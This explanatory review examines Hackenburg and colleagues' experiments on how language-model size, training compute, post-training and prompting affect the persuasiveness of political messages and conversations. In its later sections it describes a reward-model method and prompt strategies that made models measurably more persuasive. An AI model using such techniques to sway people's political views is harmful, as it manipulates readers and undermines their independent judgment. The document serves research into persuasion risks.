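# Hackenburg et al.'s log scaling law for political persuasion by language models

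## The 2024 experiment: 24 models, 720 messages and 25,982 readers

The log scaling law for political persuasion is the finding that larger language models tend to write more persuasive short political messages, with persuasiveness rising with the logarithm of model size. Making a model ten times larger therefore adds roughly the same number of points whether it starts out small or large. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported this pattern in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), after an experiment on 25,982 Americans. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), has a more cautious title, some further analyses and the same main estimates.

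### The question

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In its initial training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its average error on that task, called the loss, generally falls along a predictable curve as models get larger. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. But a lower loss does not guarantee improvement in any particular skill. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that as models grow, performance on some tasks improves only with the logarithm of size, on others it gets worse, and on a few it gets worse and then recovers. Nobody had measured which pattern political persuasion follows.

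In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Fox News reported his prediction in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023).

The AI company Anthropic published the closest thing to a measurement of how persuasiveness changes with model size on 9 April 2024, the day Hackenburg and colleagues began collecting their own data. Anthropic had five of its Claude models, from three generations, write arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics that were not very polarized, such as rules for space exploration. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their agreement again. Each generation was more persuasive than the one before, and the arguments of Claude 3 Opus, the newest model, did not differ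 significantly in persuasiveness from human ones. This trend can't be attributed to size alone, because successive generations also differ in training data and methods. Five models from one company, without parameter counts, are also not enough to fit a curve relating size to persuasiveness.

Fitting a scaling curve requires many models, as Hackenburg said in an interview for *How politically persuasive can AI be?* (2024), a case study by Prolific, the company that recruited his participants. It also requires many human readers, because there was no good automatic substitute for them. When Anthropic had models score arguments for persuasiveness, the scores correlated poorly with the persuasiveness measured from people's answers.

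### The models and their training

Hackenburg and colleagues chose 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. The models ranged about a thousandfold in size, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and came from five families: Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar architecture and training text, so comparing models within a family comes fairly close to isolating the effect of size. The team also included two frontier models (the most capable on the market at the time), OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus. Their developers have not disclosed their sizes, so the main analysis assumes 300 billion parameters for each.

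After its initial training, a language model can continue text but often ignores instructions. Developers correct this with further training, called post-training, which each developer does differently. If the researchers had used the developers' finished versions, a large model might have been more persuasive because of better post-training rather than its size. They therefore took the 22 open models before any post-training and trained them all on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, in three passes. The examples, which were not aimed at persuasion, came from a public collection named GPT-4 Alpaca. The researchers first removed those in which the answer was a refusal or mentioned being an AI.

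The team ran a pilot study with 2,325 participants to check whether such brief training was enough. They trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, each on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset, and compared them with the version released by Meta, the model's developer, which had gone through much more extensive post-training. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. This only partly supports the use of brief training, because with fewer than 600 readers per version, the pilot could easily have missed a difference of two or three points on the study's 100-point scale.

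The frontier models kept their developers' post-training instead of receiving the post-training the other models shared, so the largest models differed from the rest in training as well as size. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to be less persuasive, which would make the returns to size look smaller than they are. They find this unlikely because persuasion is closely related to skills that developers want, such as argument and creative writing, and because a developer worried about political persuasion would more plausibly train a model to refuse. Both models complied with every request. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on assumptions about what developers would probably do, which the study did not test.

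### The messages

Every model wrote three messages for each of ten positions on US policy, for a total of 30 messages per model and 720 overall. The three prompts were simple variations on a request for a persuasive text of about 200 words. They suggested no strategy and contained no information about the reader. Anthropic's earlier study used four distinct prompts, and the one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments. The slope found in the 24-model experiment therefore applies to messages written in response to a simple request.

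Some evidence supported leaving out information about the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for 8,587 people, some of them tailored to attributes such as the reader's age, religion and party. Averaged over four issues, untailored messages moved opinion by 6.20 points and correctly tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that could be due to chance.

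The ten positions came from Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, a survey experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages. Six of the ten called for:

- work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
- assisted suicide for the terminally ill
- more privatization of veterans' healthcare
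- private accounts for public workers' pensions
- more restrictions at the border
- abolition of the electoral college

The other four opposed affirmative action, taking the vote from convicted felons, banning solitary confinement for juveniles in prison, and cutting foreign aid. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted a mix of left- and right-leaning positions where neither party's supporters were already at one end of the scale, and where the earlier experiment had shown that people can be persuaded. This last criterion makes sense for comparing models, because good and bad messages get the same result on a topic where nobody changes their mind. It also means that the average effect probably overstates what the same messages would do on a randomly chosen topic.

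### The readers

Between 9 April and 17 May 2024, the team recruited adult US citizens whose first language was English through Prolific, an online panel. Participants answered some questions about themselves, took an attention check and were then randomly assigned one of the ten issues. A second random draw put 75% in the AI group, 5% in the human group and 20% in the control group. People in the AI and human groups read one message, once, and could not reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, 2025) later covered conversations. The control group read nothing, so about 20,800 of the 25,982 participants read a message.

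Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The supplementary material to an earlier study by Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2023), gives an idea of the format: is the policy a good response, is it a bad idea, does it have good consequences, and do you support it? The persuasive effect of a message is the average agreement among its readers minus the average in the control group, in percentage points. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should be similar in everything except the message. The design also avoids a weakness that Anthropic acknowledged in its own before-and-after ratings, which is that people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

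The experiment randomly assigned each reader in the AI group to one of four model size classes, then to a model within that class, with equal odds at each step. The classes contained very different numbers of models, so the number of readers per model varies widely. The approximate figures below are calculated from these odds.

| Group | Models | People in group | People per model | People per message |
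|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 5,200 | – | – |
| Human-written | – | 1,300 | – | 130 |
| Small (0.07 to 7 billion) | 14 | 4,870 | 350 | 12 |
| Medium (9 to 40 billion) | 6 | 4,870 | 810 | 27 |
| Large (69 to 72 billion) | 2 | 4,870 | 2,440 | 81 |
| Frontier | 2 | 4,870 | 2,440 | 81 |

Pythia-70M, the smallest model, had the highest dropout rate of any condition, apparently because its messages were often incoherent. Eight participants dropped out, too few to distort the results. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as 2.17% of the model's group, which implies a group of about 370.

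The uneven numbers of readers per model affect the precision of every comparison between individual models. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale, this interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimated effect for a frontier model and about 3.3 points for a small model. For the difference between a small model and a frontier model, the margin is roughly 3.4 points. When two such models are "not significantly different", their true effects could still differ by two or three points. The fitted curve is estimated more reliably than any of these pairwise differences because it uses data from all 24 models.

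### The headline estimates

The team registered its two-stage analysis before seeing the data. The first stage estimated each message's effect relative to the control group, adjusting for readers' party, ideology and political knowledge. The second, a meta-analysis, pooled those effects and related them to the natural logarithm of model size.

Messages from a model of average size, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 37.9 billion parameters, raised readers' agreement with the position they argued for by an average of 5.77 points, with a confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. A summary of the study by Bocconi University, where one of the co-authors works, mentions a 5-point swing that could decide elections, but a swing in votes is a different quantity. Average agreement could rise by six points because everyone agreed slightly more with a policy, without any votes changing. Participants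 also gave their answers in the same session in which they read the message.

The slope was 1.26 points, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.87, for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of size. One unit corresponds to multiplying the size by about 2.72. For any two sizes, the fitted difference in persuasive effect is

difference = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size).

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters increases persuasion as much as going from 70 to 140 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many additional parameters. The interval is well above zero, so larger models did persuade more in this experiment. This does not show that a logarithm describes the relationship better than other curves would, because the team had specified a logarithm in its planned analysis. The diminishing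 returns did not surprise the team. Hackenburg told Prolific that he and his co-authors had broadly expected a ceiling for messages this short.

Persuasiveness also varied considerably for reasons other than model size. After allowing for size, the meta-analysis found a standard deviation of 0.98 points between models, 2.32 between issues and 3.42 between individual messages. On the fitted slope, a gain of 3.42 points would take a fifteenfold increase in model size. Some of this variation presumably reflects small models' failures to write coherent, on-topic messages, which may also explain why larger models were more persuasive.

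### The comparison with human writers

The human group read ten messages, one per issue, that researchers had written for the 2023 experiment and that had persuaded readers there. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than these messages. Several were about as persuasive, including some with only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so Hackenburg and colleagues warned that a capable political persuader is cheaper to obtain than many had assumed.

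The finding that models matched humans is imprecise. The human group had only about 1,300 people, so even a frontier model would have needed a lead of around two points to be detectably more persuasive, on the same assumption about the scatter of answers. Ten human messages are also a small sample. If their quality varies as much as that of the models' messages, another ten from equally good authors could easily have averaged a point higher or lower. The benchmark is best taken as competent prose by social scientists, rather than the work of amateurs or a professional campaign.

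The finding that models persuade no better than people is also out of date for frontier models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The two studies used different human standards, so they do not measure progress on a common scale.

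### A liberal, Democratic and female sample

Prolific's panel does not mirror the US population, and the participants were more liberal, more Democratic and more often female than the country. If such people are unusually open to persuasion, the estimates are too high. Hackenburg and colleagues concede this and reply that the most likely result would be an overestimate of all message effects alike, which would not necessarily change the shape of the relationship between size and persuasiveness. They add that survey experiments on convenience samples have tended to agree with experiments on nationally representative ones. (The earlier GPT-4 study by Hackenburg and Margetts cannot serve as a check, since it used the same panel and had the same political skew.)

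The reply holds for the shape of the curve, but the sample's skew could still affect the numbers. If the sample's openness to persuasion added a fixed amount to every message's effect, the slope would stay at 1.26. But openness might well multiply the effects instead. If the general public were a fifth less persuadable across the board, the average effect would fall from 5.77 to about 4.6 points and the slope from 1.26 to about 1.0. The curve would still be logarithmic, but flatter. The skew could hide a different kind of curve only if liberals or women responded differently to the particular qualities of larger models' writing, for instance by caring more about polish than other readers do. Nothing in the reported results suggests this, though a sample with this make-up is not well suited to testing it.

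## What the fitted curve shows, and whether it has a ceiling

On a logarithmic scale of size, the relationship that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted is a straight line:

persuasive effect = a + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

Here a is a constant that sets the height of the line. The team assign their average effect of 5.77 points to a model with 37.9 billion parameters, the average size in the sample. But they centred the logarithm of size, and the average logarithm corresponds to a model smaller than 37.9 billion parameters, so it is unclear where on the line the 5.77 belongs. This does not affect the predicted difference between two model sizes, because a cancels out.

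### A logarithm flattens but never stops

How flat the fitted curve looks depends on whether the axis for model size is linear or logarithmic. The curve rises 10.5 points between the smallest model (70 million parameters) and the assumed size of the frontier models (300 billion). On a linear axis, 5.8 of those points fall within the first 7 billion parameters, just over 2% of the width. The other 4.7 points are spread over the remaining 98%, so the curve seems to plateau.

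The fitted curve has no ceiling, because a logarithm eventually exceeds any value. It predicts an effect 5 points larger at about 16 trillion parameters than at 300 billion, and 10 points larger than at 300 billion at about 840 trillion. Agreement can't exceed 100, so the real relationship must level off somewhere. Forecasts depend on whether it does so near the size of existing models.

The slope is also in tension with one of the article's main claims, that frontier models are "barely more persuasive" than models at least ten times smaller. On the fitted line, a tenfold difference in size corresponds to 2.9 points, half the average effect. Much of the support for the claim comes from comparisons between individual models. Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and Llama-2-13B also came close. But each small model had so few readers that the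 study could easily have missed a real gap of three points. Picking the best of 20 or so smaller models after seeing the results also tends to select models that scored well partly by luck. The comparison is decent evidence that some small models do better than the line, which predicts a gap of 4.7 points, but weaker evidence that size hardly matters.

### Five curves compared

The team first checked the planned logarithmic fit by adding a squared and then a cubed term, which would let the line bend. Neither term significantly improved the prediction.

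They then fitted five curves to the individual answers of people who had read AI messages. They had not registered this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The log-linear curve and the power law, which raises size to a fixed power, rise without limit. The other three level off. A saturating growth curve climbs steeply from the start and then flattens, a logistic curve is S-shaped when plotted against size, and a log-logistic curve is S-shaped against the logarithm of size.

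| Curve | Has a ceiling | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 187,905.62 | 187,937.14 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 187,908.47 | 187,939.99 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | No | 187,915.05 | 187,938.68 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 187,916.95 | 187,940.59 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 188,001.05 | 188,024.69 | 3.17 |

Lower is better in every column. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both measure how badly a curve fits and add a penalty for each adjustable constant, because a more flexible curve can fit noise. Only the differences in AIC or BIC between curves are meaningful. To calculate the cross-validation error, the team left out one language model at a time, refitted the curve to the other 23, and measured how far off the curve's prediction was for the omitted model.

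The log-logistic curve beats the log-linear one by 9.4 on AIC but by only 1.5 on BIC. The margins differ because the published scores imply that the log-logistic curve has one more constant, and BIC penalizes that more heavily. AIC adds 2 to the score for the extra constant, while BIC adds almost 10 for a sample of some 19,500 readers. A standard conversion turns these leads into rough odds in favor of the log-logistic curve of 110 to 1 on AIC and 2 to 1 on BIC.

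Even the BIC figure may overstate the evidence for a bend. Both criteria, used this way, treat the readers as independent observations, but the readers saw messages from only 24 models, which differ in persuasiveness by about a point for reasons other than size. If two large models happen to fall slightly below the line, counting thousands of readers separately will make that chance result look like a bend. Cross-validation is less prone to this problem because it leaves out whole models, and it puts the two curves 0.07 apart. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement over some of the alternatives is not dramatic. They also note that theoretical work in other domains favours the log-logistic form, which is modest support for a claim about political messages.

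The data rule out the saturating growth curve but can't reliably distinguish between the other four, two of which have a ceiling. The team therefore had good reason to drop the phrase "log scaling law" from the title of the journal version.

### What each curve forecasts

The choice of curve matters little within the range of the data but a lot beyond it. Hackenburg and colleagues extended the log-logistic curve from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion and 30 trillion. On that curve, messages from the 3-trillion model would be less than 1 point more persuasive than those from the 300-billion model, and those from the 30-trillion model would be 1.25 points more persuasive. On a power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. The team note that the difference between 1 and 5 points can be highly consequential in politics, for example in an election.

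The preregistered slope gives 2.9 points at 3 trillion and 5.8 at 30 trillion. Its confidence interval widens these figures to between 1.5 and 4.3 points, and between 3.0 and 8.6. (A power law should climb faster than a logarithm, so it is odd that it yields the smaller number. The likely reason is that the slope of 1.26 comes from the meta-analysis of message effects, while the team fitted the power law to individual answers, which gives more weight to the heavily read large models.)

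A forecast of "less than 1 point" therefore depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one, and the evidence for its upper end comes from very few models. Only four had more than 40 billion parameters: two open models of about 70 billion and the two frontier models, with none between those sizes. Each of the four had many readers, so its average is fairly precise, but four is still a small sample of large models.

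### How large were the frontier models?

Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each frontier model, which they call a conservative lower bound, and also tested higher figures. The main result changed little, even at assumed sizes above 1 trillion. When they compared the curves again with both models at 1.7 trillion, the AIC lead of the logistic and log-logistic curves over the others grew to between 15 and 25. This makes sense, since moving two points to the right without raising them flattens the top of the curve.

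The 1.7 trillion figure comes from leaks about GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), unconfirmed reports put the model at 1.76 to 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 blocks called experts, only two of which process any given fragment of text. But the study measures size in active parameters, those a model uses at each step. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) puts that number at roughly 280 billion for GPT-4. If the leaks are right and also hold for GPT-4-Turbo, 300 billion is close to the correct value in the study's unit, and the recheck at 1.7 trillion mixes total and active parameters. The stronger support for a ceiling found in the recheck would then mean little. No comparable leak exists for Claude-3-Opus.

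The same distinction matters for testing the forecast. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, close to the 3 trillion in the forecast. But K3 uses only about 104 billion of them at each step, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese-language article on how its developer trained it. By the study's way of counting, K3 falls between the 72-billion open model and the frontier models of 2024. Measuring its persuasiveness would help fill the gap in the data but would not test the prediction for 3 trillion.

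### Task completion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to find out why larger models persuade more. In another exploratory analysis, they scored the messages on length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and the share of moral and emotional words. None of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was, but a much cruder measure did.

They called this measure task completion. A message earned one point if its spelling, punctuation and grammar were mostly correct, one if it was mostly about the assigned issue, and one if it mostly argued for the assigned side. Two of the authors scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 581 of 600 judgements, and a third author settled the rest. GPT-4 matched the human judgements 96% of the time, so the team used it to score all 730 messages, including the ten by human writers. It agreed with them least often, 91.5% of the time, on whether a message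 argued for the assigned side.

Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect. Persuasiveness rose steeply with the score between 2.5 and 3. A model averages 2.5 if, for example, half of its 30 messages fail one of the three tests. A message that drifts off topic or defends the wrong side gives readers little reason to move towards the assigned position, so a few such failures lower a model's average even if its other messages are good.

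Larger models had fewer failures. To see whether this explained their advantage, the team added the task completion score to the meta-analysis, so that the slope measured the association between size and persuasiveness among models with the same score. The slope shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion remained a significant predictor. The frontier models already had the maximum score of 3, so if larger models persuade more only because they fail less often, even larger ones would not be more persuasive. The curve would then be S-shaped, with no persuasive effect while most messages fail, a rise as models learn to do the task, and a plateau once they all can.

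Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless say that their design can't establish mediation, which means one variable having its effect through another. The experiment randomized which messages readers saw, but not the models' sizes or task completion scores. A model that stays on topic is probably better in other ways too, and one of those unmeasured qualities could be what persuades people. Size and task completion also rise together across the 24 models, which makes their effects hard to separate. With so few models, a slope can lose statistical significance even if the true effect isn't zero.

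Task completion measures only whether a message is "for the most part" legible, on topic and on the right side, so a dull argument and a brilliant one both get the maximum score of 3. The frontier models' top scores are therefore little guide to how much room for improvement remains. However, if larger models had written noticeably stronger arguments, and readers had responded to them, the slope for model size should have stayed clearly positive after adjusting for task completion. It fell towards zero, which suggests that any such advantage was small among these models and in 200 words. This does not rule out skills that appear only in larger models or need more space, and Hackenburg et al. consider it plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text did not bring out.

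The wording of the claim became more careful on the way to publication. In the preprint's abstract, task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, and further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages. In a later abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues call task completion a "potential mediator" and write that scaling "may not much increase" persuasiveness. They also changed "barely more persuasive" to "only slightly more persuasive" in that abstract, although the older phrase remains in the body of the journal article. Bocconi University was less careful in its summary of the study, telling readers that the edge of frontier models "was just that" they more often wrote a legible, on-target message.

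### How well the slope holds up

The evidence that larger models persuade more is stronger than the evidence for a plateau. The slope remained after the team adjusted for differences between model families, so it does not merely reflect more persuasive families that happen to contain large models. It also remained after they removed Pythia-70M, an outlier whose messages readers were much more likely to recognise as AI-written. The team tried measuring scale by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in a model's initial training, but this predicted persuasiveness far less well than parameter count did. The 2025 experiments use training compute, which reflects both parameter count and the number of training tokens.

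The frontier models' different post-training is harder to deal with, because it, rather than size, could cause part of the flattening at the top. The team's pilot study helps little here because it used only one model, with 7 billion parameters. A clean test would need a model of several hundred billion parameters with the same brief post-training as the other 22.

The slope also varies so much by issue that the average is a poor guide to any particular one. The average of 1.26 covers ten policy positions, and the meta-analysis puts the standard deviation between issues at 0.87, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.56. If slopes follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of issues would have one between 0.4 and 2.1, and a tenfold increase in model size would add between 0.9 and 4.9 points on those issues. On roughly one issue in fourteen, larger models would be no more persuasive than smaller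 ones, or even less so. Some of this variation may come from how the positions were worded. Four of the ten contain "should not", sometimes followed by another negative, as in the position that the US should not deny convicted felons the right to vote. A small model could easily argue for the wrong side of these positions, which would make the benefit of size look larger on those issues. This is a guess, but it could be checked against the published messages.

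Hackenburg and colleagues did not train any of these models to persuade. They put the ceiling at about 12 points averaged over issues, but they say it could be higher for models trained specifically to persuade, even if persuasiveness grows with size in the same way. Their forecasts describe what size alone would add to a general-purpose model that writes one message to a stranger. They list training for persuasion and extended dialogue among the topics to study next.

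## The 2025 experiments: conversation, training compute and post-training

In three further experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and a larger team studied extended dialogue and training for persuasion. Participants exchanged messages with a model instructed to change their minds, rather than reading a fixed text as before.

### Three experiments in the UK

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with adults in the UK, again recruited through Prolific. The 76,977 participations in the headline sample came from 42,357 people, because the same person could join more than one experiment.

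Each participant rated a policy position on three 0–100 questions, explained their view in writing, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about non-political topics, such as cats or working from home. The team again measured persuasive effects against this group.

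The team asked participants for their opinions beforehand and adjusted for them, which makes the estimates more precise than those of 2024. The 95% margin of error is about 0.6 points for the most heavily tested open model and 1.2 for the least. But asking beforehand has the same weakness as it did in Anthropic's before-and-after ratings. This could shrink all the effects, though it should matter less for comparisons between models.

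The 19 models argued for 707 positions. The main comparison of model sizes used ten of these, including net zero emissions by 2050 and an end to tax breaks for private schools, and the later conversations used the other 697. The models also received one of eight persuasion strategies at random, whereas the 2024 prompts had suggested none.

### Persuasiveness and training compute

This time the measure of scale was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. For a standard open model it is roughly

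training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from the operations each training token takes per parameter, about two to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations.

To separate size from post-training, the team gave ten open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary chats from a public collection called Ultrachat. The first experiment produced these estimates for them:

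| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 25.9 | 1.68 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 | 2.4 | 57.6 | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 4 | 168 | 5.44 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 | 4 | 336 | 4.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 15 | 720 | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 4 | 768 | 7.35 |
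| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 3 | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 15 | 6,300 | 7.95 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 15 | 36,450 | 8.70 |

Pooling all models and all three experiments, Hackenburg and his co-authors found that a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among the models with identical post-training, but only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among models that kept their developers' post-training, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3.

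The middle figure is the best estimate of the effect of size alone. The last one is weak evidence that size stops mattering at the frontier. Its interval runs from a clear loss to a gain as large as that of the other models, and the estimate depends on compute figures that outsiders have to guess. The article's main table lists GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a table in the supplement lists four times that.

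The team also used cross-validation to compare two ways of relating persuasion to the logarithm of compute, a straight line and a flexible curve. Across all models, the two did about equally well. Among the models with identical post-training, the curve did better by 1.9 standard errors. This was just short of the usual threshold of two, so the team kept the straight line.

Judging by the table, the curve might bend near the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. From the 0.5-billion Qwen model to that one, compute rises 23-fold and the effect rises by 4.2 points. From there to the largest Llama model, compute rises more than 200-fold, but the effect rises by only 3.3 points. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown because the 7-billion model did unusually well, but the three Llama models, which were trained on the same amount of text, show a similar pattern. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters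 added 2.7 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion added less than one, although the margin of error on that last step is more than a point. As in 2024, there are signs that the effect flattens among the largest models, but too few of them were tested to be sure.

### Does conversation gain more from scale?

Hackenburg and his co-authors suggest that conversation could benefit more from scale than single messages do. They do not express the two slopes in comparable terms, but their published figures allow a rough comparison. The conversions below are this report's own calculations, not results from either paper.

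The 2024 slope is 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If the amount of training text stays fixed, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, so the slope per tenfold increase in compute is also 2.9. If developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters, ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters (the square root of ten), and the slope falls to about 1.5. The slope of 1.83 for conversations is towards the lower end of that range.

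Relating the effects in the table to parameters instead of compute is more direct. It gives a slope of about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, or 2.6 if more precise estimates get more weight, which is close to the 2.9 for single messages.

So there is no sign in these numbers that conversations gain more persuasiveness from model size than single messages do. The comparison is loose, since the two studies differ in country, issues and models, and the 2024 sample included much smaller models. Conversations could still gain more if single messages level off at the largest model sizes and conversations don't, but those sizes are where there is the least evidence.

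The 2025 experiments provide too little data to fit the upper end of the single-message curve, because only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 wrote single messages, in separate experiments on different issues. Dialogue has remained the usual format since then, including in the trials in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Conversation against a single message

Those two models do show how much a conversation adds. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5 the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation a further 3.60. In both cases the gain is about half the effect of the message. (The article gives 41% for GPT-4o, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

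Comparing conversations with single messages does not isolate the value of being able to reply. A nine-minute exchange also contains far more material than a 200-word message, and the team did not test a longer text. The single messages were also written without any of the special strategies. One of these, an instruction to supply facts, made conversations considerably more persuasive and might do the same for a fixed text.

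Conversation's advantage over single messages had also largely disappeared a month later. According to the article, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, a substantial share for one short chat. But single messages kept about half of their effect, according to the supplement. In the one experiment with both formats, the effect after a month was 3.17 points for the conversation and 3.00 for the message. The data don't show a lasting advantage, but the estimates are too rough to rule out one of a point or so.

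An earlier test found no clear advantage even at the start. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two US experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in schools with 1,819. They compared four approaches:

- a generic single message
- a single message tailored to the reader
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
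- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it mostly drew out the person's own doubts

The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points regardless of format. The motivational interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected the conversations to work best.

Argyle's team designed its experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, enough to find the gains of about 3 points that Hackenburg's team later measured. But if a conversation is 50% more persuasive than a message, the expected gain in Argyle's experiments was only 1.3 to 2 points, which the team could easily have missed. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

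The content of the conversations may also explain part of the difference. Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether the mental effort of discussion is itself persuasive, so they checked that the core arguments were similar in every format. Their interactions lasted a few minutes at most. If longer conversations persuade mainly because they fit in more arguments, an experiment with short conversations and similar arguments should find little difference between formats.

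The available meta-analysis cannot settle whether language models persuade better in conversation than with single messages. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, all from before the 2025 experiments appeared, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. It examined the format of the exchange only as a possible reason why results varied between studies. Format by itself made no significant difference (p = 0.525). In a statistical model that also included the topic and the type of language model, the AI did significantly better relative to humans in conversations than with single messages. But that statistical model estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and it also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better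 than GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may overfit, meaning that it may describe accidents of these particular studies.

### Post-training, prompts and personalization

In the 2025 experiments, several factors made as much difference as a very large increase in model size. In the most striking case, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. On the overall slope of 1.59, that gain would take about 160 times the training compute. Hackenburg and his co-authors treat the two versions as equal in size and attribute the difference to post-training, which is plausible, but OpenAI does not disclose the sizes. They also picked the largest gap they found, so it shows how much post-training can do rather than how much it usually does.

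The same data include two versions of Qwen1.5-72B. The version with the team's own brief post-training moved opinion by 6.26 points, while the version with the developer's post-training moved it by 8.68. This comparison does not depend on guesses about model size, since both versions have 72 billion parameters.

Differences in post-training could have affected the 2024 curve, because only the two frontier models had their developers' post-training. If such training makes single messages more persuasive too, the true curve is flatter at the top than the fitted one. The 2024 pilot found no such benefit, so this is only a possibility.

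The team then tried to train for persuasion directly. Their first method was imitation. They selected about 9,000 conversations that had shifted opinions more than expected and trained Llama models to produce similar ones. This added 0.26 points, which could be chance. The second method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies:

1. The team cut 56,283 conversations from the first experiment into partial ones, each ending at a different turn.
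2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a partial conversation, how far the person's opinion would eventually move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This post-training made two Llama models more persuasive by an average of 2.32 points. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, above the 7.64 points of the ordinary 405-billion-parameter version, which took 50 times as much compute to train. The smaller model was also at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

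Hackenburg and his co-authors conclude that people with few computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. The experiment only partly supports this, because the small model wrote the replies but a frontier model chose among them at every turn. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. The team did not test whether a small reward model would choose as well.

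The method did much less for models that their developers had already post-trained, adding 0.63 points on average. One likely reason is that these models write more uniform drafts, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

The model's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than the simple instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values was 0.78 points less persuasive, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first listens at length, was 1.53 points less persuasive. Storytelling made no difference. These results apply to the techniques as language models use them, and people may well use them better.

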